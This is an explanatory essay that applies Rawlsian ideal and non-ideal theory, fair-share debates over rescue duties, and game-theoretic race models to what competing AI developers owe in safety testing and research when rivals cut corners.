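# Ideal and non-ideal theory and the safety obligations of competing AI developers

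## What ideal and non-ideal theory are, and why the difference matters for AI developers

Ideal theory works out moral or political principles on the assumption that people comply with them and that conditions are favourable. Non-ideal theory is about what people owe when some do not comply, or when conditions are unfavourable. The American philosopher John Rawls introduced the two terms in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote about the justice of a whole society. The distinction also bears on what a company building advanced AI systems owes when it believes that every company in its position ought to take some precaution, but a competitor does not take it.

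Suppose a developer has concluded that nobody should release a model above a certain capability level until outside experts have spent six weeks testing whether it would help an attacker break into computer networks. A rival then releases a comparable model after a week of internal checks. The developer may think it must still complete the six weeks of testing, because the rival's haste doesn't make its own model safer. It may think it must now do more, because somebody also has to deal with the danger from the rival's model. Or it may think it no longer has to wait, because the delay would lose it customers and protect no one. In general terms, these answers are that when others don't do their part, one should do exactly one's fair share (the part each would have to do if all did theirs), more than that, or less. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, finds situations that favour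 each answer and doubts that any single principle covers them all.

### The race between developers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A safety obligation is a company's moral duty to limit the risk of serious harm from its systems, whether or not a law requires it. These companies are in a race, in the sense that each gains by being early and precautions take time. Being early attracts customers, investment and researchers who want to work on the best models. Testing and security work take up weeks, staff and computing hardware that could have gone into the next model.

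This gives the race the structure of a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. For example, two developers deciding whether to apply a safeguard might each rank the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: only it skips the safeguard, both apply it, both skip it, only it applies it. Each developer then does better by skipping the safeguard, whatever the other does. So both skip it, although each would have preferred that both apply it. People outside the companies bear much of the added risk, but the developers can rank the outcomes without considering them.

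A developer that seriously fears an accident may rank the outcomes differently, preferring that both developers take care even to being the only one to cut corners. It then faces the assurance problem of needing good reason to expect the other to comply. Either ranking describes only what the developers want, so a company can accept the description and still be obligated to provide the safeguard.

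Little published work explicitly applies Rawls's distinction to AI companies. The philosophers discussed below write about citizens, states, refugees and train passengers. This report extends some of their arguments to AI developers, and the wording shows where it does.

### Strict compliance, and why Rawls put ideal theory first

In the ideal part of his theory, Rawls imagines a well-ordered society. The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon's entry *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2014) summarises this as a society in which everyone acts justly and does their part in upholding just institutions. Rawls calls this assumption strict compliance, and other writers call it full compliance. He also assumes favourable conditions, meaning that the society has enough economic and social development to make justice possible. He meant this second assumption to limit when his principles apply. For example, he gives equal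 liberty absolute priority over improving the economic position of the worst off only once a society has reached a certain level of development.

Non-ideal theory then takes up punishment, just war and ways of opposing unjust regimes. Rawls admitted that he wrote little about these, but he held that ideal theory comes first because it gives the only basis for understanding them systematically. He also expected a conception of perfect justice to help in practice, by showing that the most urgent injustices are those that depart furthest from it and by giving reformers a goal. *Partial Compliance Theory*, a survey chapter by Kugelberg and Stemplowska on what morality demands when people fall short of it, calls both claims controversial. Rawls himself qualified the first, since he left it largely to intuition to judge how far an injustice departs from perfect justice, and he allowed that extreme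 and tangled cases may have no satisfactory answer.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska also favor starting with strict compliance because working out what everyone would owe if everyone complied can help remove self-serving bias. Applied to AI developers, this may be the best practical argument for doing some ideal theory first. A company that begins with a list of its rivals' failures has an interest in finding that those failures reduce its own duties. If it has already worked out which safeguard all developers owe, it at least has to explain each reduction from that standard.

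Kugelberg and Stemplowska think it inaccurate to say that Rawls's theory as a whole simply assumes strict compliance, though political philosophers often describe it that way. Rawls asks under what conditions people could sustain strict compliance, given what we know of their capacities. The question would make no sense if he had taken compliance for granted, and it points towards the other idea he attached to ideal theory.

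### The realistic utopia

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a book on relations between societies, Rawls used the term "realistic utopia" for the best arrangement that people as they are could bring about and sustain under laws as they might be, a phrase adapted from Rousseau. Laurence (2023), in *Justice in Theory and Practice*, explains that for Rawls the utopia is a just society, which is the long-range goal of political action. It has to be realistic because a goal must be compatible with the facts about human beings, including their foibles and limited knowledge, and with the historical conditions of actual societies. Non-ideal theory then starts from present injustice and looks for steps towards that goal that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work.

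In *Constructivism, Strict Compliance, and Realistic Utopianism*, Laurence (2017) argues that Rawls conflates two conceptions of ideal theory, strict compliance and realistic utopia. The two differ in their criteria for sorting theories into ideal and non-ideal, the concerns that motivate them, and their practical consequences. Laurence constructs a coherent combination of the two on Rawls's behalf but finds it unsatisfactory too. In his view, the realistic utopia is well motivated and strict compliance should be given up.

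Laurence developed the argument in *Agents of Change* (2021). *Laurence, Agents of Change*, a review by Wiens (2022), sets out the reasoning. On the compliance conception, philosophers identify right relations between members of a society by imagining that individuals and institutions comply flawlessly. On what Laurence calls the teleological conception, a just society is a practical good that people should pursue. Together, these conceptions imply that people in the actual world should try to bring about a society of flawless compliance, but there are strong reasons to believe that nobody can. One of the conceptions must therefore be rejected, and Laurence rejects the compliance conception. He also objects to it on independent grounds, arguing that a theory of justice must include an account of how to respond justly to wrongdoing, so it has to allow for some wrongdoing.

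An invented example from AI shows how much the two can differ. Under an honour rule, every developer stops training a model as soon as its own tests reveal a dangerous capability, tells the others, and resumes when all agree that it is safe. There are no inspectors or penalties. If every developer obeyed, the rule would work and cost little to run. But suppose nobody could get the developers to obey it, because each runs its tests in private, a secret training run is profitable, and no company can tell whether the others have stopped. An inspection rule would instead give outsiders access to the data centres and impose heavy fines on companies that cheat. Its designers expect some cheating and hope to catch most of it.

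If we assume strict compliance, the honour rule is better, since paying inspectors achieves nothing when no one cheats. But the honour rule does not qualify as a realistic utopia. Rawls would not have chosen it, because he asked what people could sustain, but the comparison illustrates Laurence's worry that assuming strict compliance leads us to overlook the parts of an arrangement that exist because people break rules. A developer also cannot safely assume that keeping the honour rule while others break it is the next best thing. According to the theorem of the second best, once one condition of the best outcome is out of reach, meeting the remaining conditions may not be the best course.

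Wiens doubts that Laurence's theory is still utopian. Critics of ideal theory such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson already accept practical goals (hers is a racially integrated democratic society) and object only to goals that ignore how people actually behave. Wiens thinks Laurence in effect joins these critics once he allows wrongdoing in his just society. Laurence holds that a theory may allow for noncompliance up to the point where we would no longer call the society just. For AI developers, that limit seems to matter more than whether the theory counts as utopian. An arrangement under which half the companies skip their tests would be very easy to sustain, but no one would call it safe. Somebody still has to decide how much cheating a tolerable arrangement can contain, because an arrangement can be realistic without being tolerable.

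### What strict compliance is still good for

May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, defends the assumption of strict compliance, but not as a goal. He grants that a reasonably just society, with institutions that allow for human frailty, could plausibly guide reform as well as a perfectly just one. He argues that in any cooperative scheme, large or small, people who genuinely cooperate are accountable to each other as well as to whoever is in charge, so each has the moral standing to demand that the others follow the rules.

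May explains this standing through two train journeys. On the first, Anne describes on the phone how she will wreck a friend's romance by spreading lies. Bruno, a stranger in the next seat, can see that her plan is wrong, but it is not his place to demand that she drop it. On the second, the same conversation takes place in the quiet car. Bruno may now demand that she end the call, and he may fetch the conductor if she refuses, although a phone call is a far smaller wrong than the lies. May compares the link between Anne's breach and Bruno's duty to a tripwire. Bruno ordinarily has a duty not to bother her, but when she breaks a rule they share as passengers, she suspends that duty, other things being equal.

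Strict compliance has priority because a sanction makes sense only as a response to a breach or the threat of one. Rules about sanctions therefore depend on prior rules about what the participants owe each other when no one has breached them, which is the situation of strict compliance. Likewise, criticising Anne's call as unfair means measuring it against a standard, and that standard cannot already incorporate her breach.

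Such rules can survive some violations. The quiet car rule still holds when one passenger is loud, but if everyone is talking, it no longer applies and Bruno can't demand silence. May's other everyday case is a crowd of workers at a lunch counter, who ought to form a queue. They still ought to queue if a few people jump ahead. If the queue dissolves altogether, a worker may squeeze through to the window, but she still may not elbow or shove anybody. A full theory of the scheme needs further rules for these situations, and May thinks those rules come after the rule for strict compliance.

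His argument is easier to extend to AI developers than Rawls's own, because it does not need a perfect society or even a permanent arrangement. A testing rule among a handful of companies could be as temporary as a lunch queue. If the companies share such a rule and one breaks it, the rule still stands, and the others have grounds to complain or to withdraw some cooperation they would otherwise owe. If nearly everyone ignores the rule, it no longer binds them as a rule between competitors. Much therefore depends on whether the companies share a scheme, since competitors that have never accepted common terms may be closer to the strangers on the first train.

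May's examples contain a further distinction that is probably more important for safety. If Anne began to beat her child, Bruno could demand that she stop because they belong to the same society, not because of the rules for passengers. A developer's duty not to endanger the public looks similar, since it doesn't arise from the developer's association with other developers. The collapse of an industry rule could therefore end what rivals may demand of each other without changing what each owes to outsiders.

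Other defenders make more modest claims for assuming strict compliance. *The Value of Ideal Theory*, a chapter on Rawls, distinguishes using idealising assumptions as a method from setting out criteria for a perfectly just institution. It defends the method within limits, partly because assuming strict compliance helps to separate questions of distribution from questions of retribution. For AI developers, that would mean working out how to divide the burden of testing before asking how to penalise a company that shirks its share.

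Ismael (2016), in *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization in Political Theory*, compares ideal theory with the idealised systems of physics, which leave out factors present in real ones. She thinks a model that assumes strict compliance shows the content of justice particularly clearly but has no special authority to determine it. She treats ideal and non-ideal theory as a division of labour, but does not accept Rawls's view that ideal theory comes first. In her account, people start with the practical problem of making the world better, and the two parts of the theory develop together and should be judged by how well they deal with that problem.

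None of these arguments shows that anyone should aim at a world without violations, so they don't refute Laurence's central point. They do support assuming strict compliance for a narrower purpose. Kugelberg and Stemplowska distinguish asking what a single requirement would achieve if everyone followed it from describing a whole society in which everyone follows every requirement. They regard the first as inescapable, partly because people might in fact comply, and see less need for the second. A company or regulator that proposes a testing rule should be able to explain what the rule would achieve if all developers followed it. If it would achieve nothing even then, there is little point in discussing enforcement.

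### Two questions about partial compliance

Partial compliance occurs when some of those to whom a norm applies do not follow it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska distinguish two questions it raises, and both recur in the cases that follow.

One question in non-ideal theory is what people who plan to comply should do, given that others will not. Just war theory addresses a question of this kind, since it sets requirements for a state under attack on the assumption that this state will observe them even if the attacker does not. An AI developer that intends to keep its safety obligations faces the same question when a rival drops them.

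The other question is how to frame requirements when anyone subject to them may fail to meet them. Early in the Covid pandemic, people who discussed lockdown rules had to consider what they could expect of a public inclined to carry on as before. Similarly, economists who use public choice theory to study how officials behave assume that officials will feel the pull of self-interest, and look for incentives that produce good results anyway. In AI, legislators face this question, and so does a developer writing its own safety policy, since the managers who apply the policy in two years' time may be under more pressure than those who drafted it.

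A company can thus face both questions, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the other. Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate this danger with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection to Rawls. Rawls permits higher pay for skilled workers when it is necessary to get them to work in ways that benefit the worst off. Cohen replied that if these workers could take the jobs without the extra money, and can be criticized for demanding it, the inequality is necessary only from the policy-maker's point of view. From the workers' point of view, it is a choice, and in some ways they resemble kidnappers who demand a ransom.

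The same point applies to an AI company that uses competition as an excuse. A legislator can reasonably treat companies' reluctance to wait as a fact, and write rules that reduce what they lose by waiting. But a company can't excuse itself by citing its own reluctance as if it had no control over it. When a chief executive says the market rules out six weeks of testing, this is partly because of what rivals will do, which the company can't control. It may also be because of how much market share the company is willing to lose, which is the company's own decision.

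Anyone who makes rules for people who may break them also has to decide how much failure to expect, which Kugelberg and Stemplowska consider hard. Assuming that people will never act better than they do now may give up too much. David Estlund, another critic of Rawls, goes further and denies that people's unwillingness to do what justice demands counts against the demand at all. Another problem arises when the enforcers are themselves at fault. Kugelberg and Stemplowska imagine an international body of states that have all refused to admit refugees and now want to force other states to admit them. The body may wrong the states it coerces, yet those states may have no right to resist, because they owe the refugees admission anyway. A developer that skipped its own safety tests and then campaigned for a law requiring everyone to run them would be in a comparable position. Its rivals could fairly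 resent the campaign, but they would still be obliged to run the tests.

### The standard, the present duty and the goal

Arguments about developers' obligations often fail to distinguish the standard for judging conduct, the duty a developer has now, and the arrangement it should work towards. The six-week test can be used to separate them.

If all developers ought to test for six weeks, then a rival that tested for one week fell short of that standard, whatever anyone else decides to do next. That failure is worth recording. Kugelberg and Stemplowska argue that a comparison with full compliance shows what was lost through noncompliance, and that knowing who failed to comply matters for deciding who should bear those losses, even if nobody seeks compensation.

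The developer's present duty is what it should do given that its rival has released a model. That might still be six weeks of testing, with or without a public warning about the rival's model. It might instead be a shorter test that concentrates on dangers the rival's model has not already created. Assuming strict compliance is not enough to decide between these options, because the situation would not arise if everyone complied.

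The arrangement to work towards could be different again. It might be a law with inspectors and a four-week test, if legislators have good evidence that companies would comply with that but evade a six-week requirement. Someone can support that law without believing that four weeks of testing is what developers really owe. A developer that supports it may have to test for longer than four weeks until there are inspectors to make the shorter test reliable.

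Each step from one of these to another needs its own argument. If a rule would be best when everyone follows it, it does not follow that a developer should keep it alone. Nor does a developer's good excuse for breaking the rule today show that the rule never applied to it. Companies have more to gain from the second inference, because it turns one developer's temporary release from a duty into a lower standard for the whole industry. The next developer to fall behind can then cite that standard as the one it has to meet.

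## Ten rescuers and ten drowning children: what is owed when others do not do their part

In a case from the philosopher Peter Singer, ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults stand on the shore. Each adult could rescue all ten children, but suppose that each morally ought to rescue one. If nine of the adults walk away, what must the remaining adult do? A developer faces a similar question when its rivals neglect their part of a common safety effort, although the comparison holds for only some of its obligations.

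Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe two main answers. On the makes-no-difference view, it does not matter why the last adult is alone. She would have to rescue all ten children if a fallen tree had blocked the others' path, so she has to rescue all ten when the others leave by choice. On the fair share view, other people's failure to do their part may change what she should do, but it never obliges her to bear more than her fair share of the burden. She has to rescue one child, and the adults who left are at fault for what happens to the other nine.

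Act-consequentialists, who hold that people must always do whatever has the best consequences, readily accept the makes-no-difference view. They treat a bystander's refusal as one more fact about the situation, which can affect the result because one adult who rescues ten children may suffer more than ten adults who rescue one each. People who think morality does not always require us to pursue the best outcome can also accept the view, as long as the rescuer's burden stays reasonable. On either view, only the burden on the last adult limits her duty, regardless of what the others should have done.

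### The case for stopping at a fair share

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy gave the fair share view its most sustained defence in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He starts from the common complaint that utilitarianism demands too much. Singer, for example, argued that affluent people should give to famine relief until giving more would leave them worse off than the people they help. Murphy thinks the complaint does little more than affirm the status quo. He objects instead that a principle like Singer's makes unfair demands on those who comply when others do not. In Singer's example, £5 from each affluent person would have been enough, and the demand on any one donor becomes enormous only because most of the others give nothing.

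Berg (2015), in *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, reconstructs Murphy's argument before criticising it. On this argument, beneficence, the duty to help others, belongs to the group of all people able to help, who should divide its costs fairly. Murphy objects to passing the work of members who do nothing on to the rest, because this treats people who chose not to help as if they had been unable to. He concludes that others' noncompliance cannot raise a complier's burden above her fair share. Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, had already stated this as a "compliance condition", under which a principle of beneficence should not demand more of people as expected compliance falls.

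Murphy's condition limits how much a person must sacrifice, but it does not settle how she must contribute. If other donors stop giving to a charity, someone who is doing her part may have to switch her donation to it, though she need not give more. The condition also does not permit anyone to do less than she would have owed if everyone had complied, so it does not support a company that cites its rivals' failures as a reason for doing less.

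The political philosopher David Miller reaches a similar conclusion by considering who is responsible for the failure. His *Taking up the slack?* (2013) discusses agents who could avert a harm by acting together and could divide the responsibility fairly among themselves. In later work, summarised by Kugelberg and Stemplowska, he argues that people who fail to comply, unlike fallen trees, are moral agents. They are responsible for their own failures, so it would be wrong to impose the extra burden on people who have complied. L. Jonathan Cohen, an earlier defender of fair shares, applied the same thought to blame. According to the Pomona College course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Cohen held that someone who has done her fair share can fail to prevent a death without letting anyone die.

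The idea of a fair share depends on imagining strict compliance. Moen (2022), in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, thinks this is why Rawls assumed it, and defends him against critics who say he avoided the hard problem of getting people to comply. Moen argues that the assumption fixes how much each person would have to contribute to just institutions if everybody contributed, and that this amount limits what institutions may demand when some people contribute nothing. On this view, people who do more may make their society better but not more just. Moen is far less confident that the model can serve as a goal for reform, since attempts to enforce ideal rules can leave everyone worse off.

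In *Ideal Theory and Its Fairness Role* (2022), Moen notes that this constraint applies to institutions, whereas Murphy's limit applies to the moral duties of individuals. So a regulator might treat a careful developer unfairly by charging it for a rival's failure to do its part, even if the developer had a moral duty to make up the shortfall voluntarily.

Moen also reports Rawls's worry that arrangements which ask people for more than their fair share will be unstable. A real rescue effort gives this worry some support. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) describes how a boat carrying around 500 migrants from Libya sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than 300. Italy responded with a naval search and rescue programme that saved some 200,000 people in the year it ran. The programme was expensive, and Italy asked the rest of the European Union to share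 the cost. The EU's border agency then took over with its own operation, which critics fault for concentrating on border control, and thousands of people still die or go missing on the crossing each year. Italy's complaint about its partners seems fair, but the people in the water bore the consequences of the dispute.

### Why the last adult may owe more

Berg tests Murphy's view on a smaller case. Andrew and Bethany are the only adults near a pond where two children are drowning. Andrew saves one child and Bethany keeps walking. On Berg's reading, Murphy accepts that Andrew has no duty to save the second child unless he could do so without any sacrifice. Murphy adds that if Andrew let the child drown, we would react mainly to his appalling character and much less to a terribly wrong act. Berg replies that it is hard to see what would make his character appalling other than his failure to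 do something he was obliged to do.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska read Murphy as conceding more than this, allowing that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, although it would apply to recurring ones. They also report that Miller recognises a humanitarian obligation to step in at the pond but denies that it is a duty of justice. Moen makes a comparable exception for a case devised by the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, in which two boats each carry enough life jackets for a whole group of swimmers and one boat leaves. The remaining crew may have to supply all the swimmers, because the benefit to them is great and the burden on the crew is small. Rawls himself recognised a duty to aid others when one can do so without excessive risk or loss.

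These concessions let the fair share view avoid its worst result, but it then applies to fewer cases. Its defenders now have to explain what counts as an emergency, and why a person in mortal danger has a weaker claim if others were in the same danger last month.

Murphy derives each individual's duty from the collective one. Stemplowska grants this derivation for the sake of argument but asks why it should happen only once. If five of the ten adults leave, the group's duty is still to save ten children, so each of the five who remain could now owe two rescues. To avoid this result, Murphy has to fix everyone's share at a particular moment. But one adult may reach the pond at 10.05 and another twenty seconds later, and Stemplowska sees no non-arbitrary way to choose that moment.

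Victor Tadros, another critic, imagined one adult saving all ten children without any detectable sacrifice. If shares were fixed, each of the other nine adults would still have a duty to save a child, although no child is left in the water. If we say their duties have lapsed, we accept that what people owe depends partly on what others have already done.

This example seems to count against permanently fixed shares more than against Murphy's compliance condition. A ceiling on people's burdens allows those burdens to fall to zero. Murphy could add that they can't rise because that would be unfair to those who comply. The timing objection is harder to answer, because even a ceiling depends on who belongs to the group. This is a practical difficulty for AI developers, since companies enter and leave the industry and each change would alter everyone's share.

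The philosopher Anja Karnein argues that there can be a duty to take up the slack even when doing so is unfair. In her view, what people owe to those in need is separate from their relations with others who share the duty. The last adult has a serious complaint against the nine who left, but not against the children.

Finley blames the unfairness on the people who walk away, whereas Murphy and Miller blame it on any principle that requires more of those who comply. In Finley's view, the defectors wrong both the children they fail to rescue and the person who has to do their work. Finley agrees with Karnein that this unfairness does not weaken the duty to take up the slack, but counts towards any compensation the defectors owe the rescuer. This seems to meet Miller's concern, because the defectors remain responsible for their failure even when somebody else saves the children.

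Cohen also worried about incentives. If everyone knows that conscientious people must make up any shortfall, someone tempted to hold back can reason that the outcome will be the same either way. Finley answers by distinguishing what we predict of people from what we may require of them. I may predict that you will save both children if I stay on the shore, but I still owe one of the rescues. Finley admits that this does not help if Cohen's point is purely psychological. For companies the psychological point may well matter more, since a firm that is sure its rivals will make up its shortfall has a commercial reason to hold back.

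None of this settles how much extra the last adult owes, and Finley deliberately leaves the question open. Berg looks for an answer in W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and repairing wrongs, and must act on whichever is weightiest in the circumstances. The duty to help becomes weightier as more needs go unmet, so a person can owe more when others don't comply, but competing duties limit the increase. Where the limit lies is a matter of judgement, which makes the position plausible but not very precise.

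### Three companies and a shared research programme

An invented example shows how much a developer would have to pay under each of the two views. Suppose three equally wealthy companies ought to fund a research programme on methods for detecting dangerous capabilities in AI models. The programme costs $90 million a year, so each company owes $30 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens when one or two of them refuse to pay.

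| Companies that pay | Each pays, fair share view | Left unfunded | Each pays if they redistribute | Left unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Two | 30 | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| One | 30 | 60 | 90 | 0 |

If n companies ought to fund a task costing T and only k of them pay, each paying company owes T/n on the fair share view and T/k under redistribution. When one of three companies refuses to pay its share of research costing 90 million, the fair share view leaves a third of the research undone, while redistribution raises each remaining company's bill by half, from 30 million to 45 million. Tadros identified, and criticised, an intermediate view on which noncompliance can raise people's burdens above their fair share, but not as far as an innocent shortfall would. On that view, the two remaining companies might owe 40 million each, leaving 10 million unfunded.

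If the third company had gone bankrupt instead of refusing to pay, Murphy could agree that the other two owe 45 million each, because only two companies could still help. But if the third company is solvent and simply declines, he would say they owe only 30 million each. In both cases the same research is missing and the same people go without its protection. As in the fallen tree case, this seems to favour redistribution, at least while the two companies can afford the extra 15 million each.

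Suppose two companies defect and no company can reasonably pay more than 45 million. The one that complies pays 45 million, and half the programme goes unfunded. Either defector might then argue that its refusal added nothing to the complier's bill, because if it had paid and the other defector had not, the two paying companies would still have owed 45 million each. Finley discusses a case with the same structure, in which three swimmers should each save two of six children and none can save more than three. Finley's answer draws on Alvin Goldman's account of voting, in which a vote for the winning candidate contributes to the victory even if the candidate would have won without it. In the same way, each refusal contributes to the complier's burden.

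The example assumes that two-thirds of the money buys something useful, which might be false, for instance if the programme needs a single testing facility that costs the full 90 million. Kugelberg and Stemplowska set such cases aside when they discuss the pond. Moen reports Valentini's view that a person may do nothing when others' noncompliance makes it foreseeably pointless to do her share. That could release the two companies from paying for a facility that nobody can complete, but they would still have to spend the money on safety research that works at a smaller scale. A company that calls its contribution pointless should be able to explain why no such research exists.

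A defector may also use the shared programme that the others have funded, perhaps by advertising its models as safe because the programme exists. Moen describes Tamar Schapiro's argument that other people's noncompliance does not cancel an obligation merely by making compliance less effective, but can weaken it if complying would turn one into a tool for someone else's private ends. On this reasoning, the two companies should put up with some free-riding, but they might be entitled to withhold research that the third company was using mainly to mislead its customers.

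### Duties to help and duties not to harm

Murphy's principle applies only to duties to help. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain, he contrasts these with duties not to harm, which each individual has separately. A drowning child has a claim to be rescued by the people who can help, and they can divide the work. The child also has a claim against everyone not to be pushed into the pond. So if nine of the ten adults leave, the tenth still may not push a child in, even if it is unclear how many she must rescue.

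*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws a similar distinction within human rights and applies it to AI. People's rights against certain kinds of harm restrict how anyone may use a technology, while their rights to essentials such as food and health care can require others to assist them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge a doubt about whether technologists must provide this assistance, because the drafters of human rights law had mainly states in mind. There is much less room for such a doubt about harm, since a company that endangers people can't reply that protecting them is a job for governments.

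The argument about fair shares therefore leaves some of a developer's safety obligations unchanged. The developer must not release a system that exposes outsiders to grave risk, and it must test the system well enough to know whether it does. It must also secure its model against thieves who would use it to cause serious damage. These precautions can cost it sales to less cautious rivals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies may have too little incentive to prevent harms to third parties. But nothing in Murphy's argument allows a developer to avoid the lost sales by releasing an unsafe model, which shifts the burden from its shareholders to people who never agreed to bear it.

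Competition is also a poor excuse here because the companies themselves contribute to it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses companies that might mistreat emulations of human brains because they fear falling behind. If every company acted on that fear, they would intensify the competition, whereas the pressure would ease if they all disregarded it. The passage concerns harm to the emulations, but the reasoning also applies to companies that endanger the public. Whether one company's restraint reduces the total danger is a separate question.

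Other obligations are duties to help, and these do raise the question of fair shares. They include funding shared research and defending the public against rivals' systems, for example by helping hospitals repair software that a rival's model has learned to attack. A developer that did not create the danger can reasonably ask why it should pay more because those who did will not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) strengthens this complaint by arguing that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry and has an incentive to cut corners while its competitors bear most of the cost. But if that is right, a careful company that defends the public against a rival's system is also protecting its own business, so it should not count all of that spending as taking up the slack.

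### Obligations that are hard to classify

A developer that makes a model worth stealing and decides where to keep it is like a quarry owner who decides how to store explosives. The owner has a duty to lock the store whether or not other quarries lock theirs. Helping another quarry buy locks would be a duty to help, if it is a duty at all. Security against theft is still a less clear case than releasing a dangerous model, because a thief's decision comes between the developer's conduct and the harm, so one might see protecting the public from thieves as a kind of help.

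Risks that accumulate are a harder case. Suppose the public could tolerate a total risk of three units from three companies, and fairness allows each company one unit. One company creates two. The duty not to harm seems to require each of the others to stay within one unit, whatever their rival does. But the total is now four, and it will return to three only if some company cuts back. Going below one's own allowance to compensate for the rival looks more like taking up the slack, so Murphy's ceiling might apply. This reasoning depends on the allowances being defensible, and companies have an obvious interest in setting theirs generously. If a single unit would expose people to a grave risk, no division among the companies could make it acceptable.

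A developer may also have helped to cause the danger it is now asked to defend against. It may have published a technique that the rival used, or announced a release date that led the rival to shorten its tests. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that people who fail to comply may owe compensation to those they harm, and that even people who complied fully may have duties to put things right when their deliberate actions have badly affected others. So a company cannot always treat a rival's dangerous system like a child who fell into the pond before the company arrived. If its own conduct contributed to the danger, it may owe more than an equal share of the defence, and its complaint of unfairness is weaker.

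Finally, one developer may be the only party able to help in time. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when a technology is the only way to secure people's basic rights, as a drug may be during an epidemic, urgent need can override the owner's right to exclusive control. Suppose a rival's system is attacking hospital networks and only one company has a model that can find and close the gaps. That company is nearly in the position of the last adult at the pond. Kugelberg and Stemplowska read Murphy's limit as not applying to some emergencies, and this may be one of them. If such attacks came every month, the limit would apply again on their reading, and the company could ask the others to pay their shares. Even then, it would be hard to defend leaving the hospitals without help while the company waited for an answer.

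## Models of the race: what one developer's restraint achieves

Each rescue at the pond saves a child, however many rescues the last adult owes. The effect of a developer's restraint is harder to predict, because its rivals may react to it. A company that holds back a model for six weeks of testing makes that model safer, but it also changes what its rivals can gain by hurrying. They may slow down as well, carry on as before, or speed up to take its customers. The total risk to the public depends on which they do, and economists and game theorists have built models to work it out.

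### The theorem of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theory of the second best. Their theorem concerns an economy that reaches its best state only when several conditions hold together. If one of them cannot be met, reaching the best state still attainable will in general require departing from the others too. Suppose efficiency requires steel and aluminium each to sell for what one more tonne costs to produce, but a monopolist sells steel at twice that price and nobody can stop it. If aluminium makers still sell at cost, buyers will use aluminium for jobs that steel could do with fewer resources. A higher price for aluminium might then leave the economy better off, even though it breaks a second condition.

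In David Estlund's example, two pills cure a patient who takes both, but either pill alone makes her worse. If she can get only one, she should not take it, even though one pill is closer to the ideal treatment than none. David Wiens argued more generally in 2015 that political ideals contribute nothing to our knowledge of which principles to implement in unjust circumstances. In 2020 he extended Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem from economic policies to moral and political principles.

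An AI developer might reason that it should take a precaution now because things would go best if every developer took it. This assumes that one developer's precaution improves matters whatever the others do. The theorem shows that this assumption needs evidence, not that it is false. A developer that wants to skip the precaution also needs evidence, because the theorem does not imply that a precaution becomes useless once another developer neglects it.

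### Three developers and a yearly risk

An invented example shows when the premise holds. Three developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe if they rush and a 0.5% chance if they are careful. The risks are independent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), where each p is one developer's risk.

| What the developers do | Yearly risk from each | Total yearly risk |
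|---|---|---|
| All three rush | 2%, 2%, 2% | 5.9% |
| One is careful, the others carry on | 0.5%, 2%, 2% | 4.4% |
| All three are careful | 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 1.5% |
| One withdraws, the others carry on | 0%, 2%, 2% | 4.0% |
| One withdraws, the others speed up | 0%, 3%, 3% | 5.9% |
| One is careful, the others speed up | 0.5%, 3%, 3% | 6.4% |

If its rivals don't change their behavior, one developer's care always lowers the total risk, by about a third as much as care by all three would. The theorem of the second best matters only when the rivals respond. If one developer withdraws and each of the others then takes enough extra risk to reach 3%, the public is no safer than before. If the developer stays and is careful while its rivals speed up by the same amount, the public is worse off than if all three had rushed.

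One developer's care raises the total risk only if each rival's risk rises above about 2.7%, an increase of more than a third. That could happen if the rivals hire the developer's researchers or feel they can now win. They might instead take less risk because they no longer have a third competitor close behind. If each cut its risk to 1.5%, the total would fall to 3.5%. The argument that a careful company should stay in the race relies partly on the possibility that withdrawing achieves nothing.

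### Early models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is one of the first formal models of this competition. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster. In the model, additional teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, which also rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

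In this model, only the winner's safety affects the danger, so a careful team that loses does nothing directly to reduce it. In the example with three developers, each company adds its own risk. This difference affects the value of one company's restraint more than any of the numbers does. A single-winner model suits the case where the first very advanced system determines the outcome. If several companies' systems can each cause serious harm, a losing company's precautions still protect people.

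Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make it rational for companies to take care together. The three authors, then at OpenAI, called it cooperation when a company maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety. They did not mean that companies should stop competing, since rivals can agree on safety and still compete on everything else. A company that expects its rival to cooperate with probability p should cooperate if

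p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the value to it of mutual care, b of being careful alone, c of being careless alone, and d of mutual carelessness.

Say these values are 10, 0, 8 and 3. The company prefers mutual care to everything else, so it faces the assurance problem, and it should be careful only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above 60%. If customers or insurers reward a company that is careful alone, raising b from 0 to 2, the probability need only be above one third. But if being careless alone is worth 12 instead of 8, the company does better by being careless, however much it trusts its rival. Askell and her co-authors list five things that favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome when nobody takes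 care.

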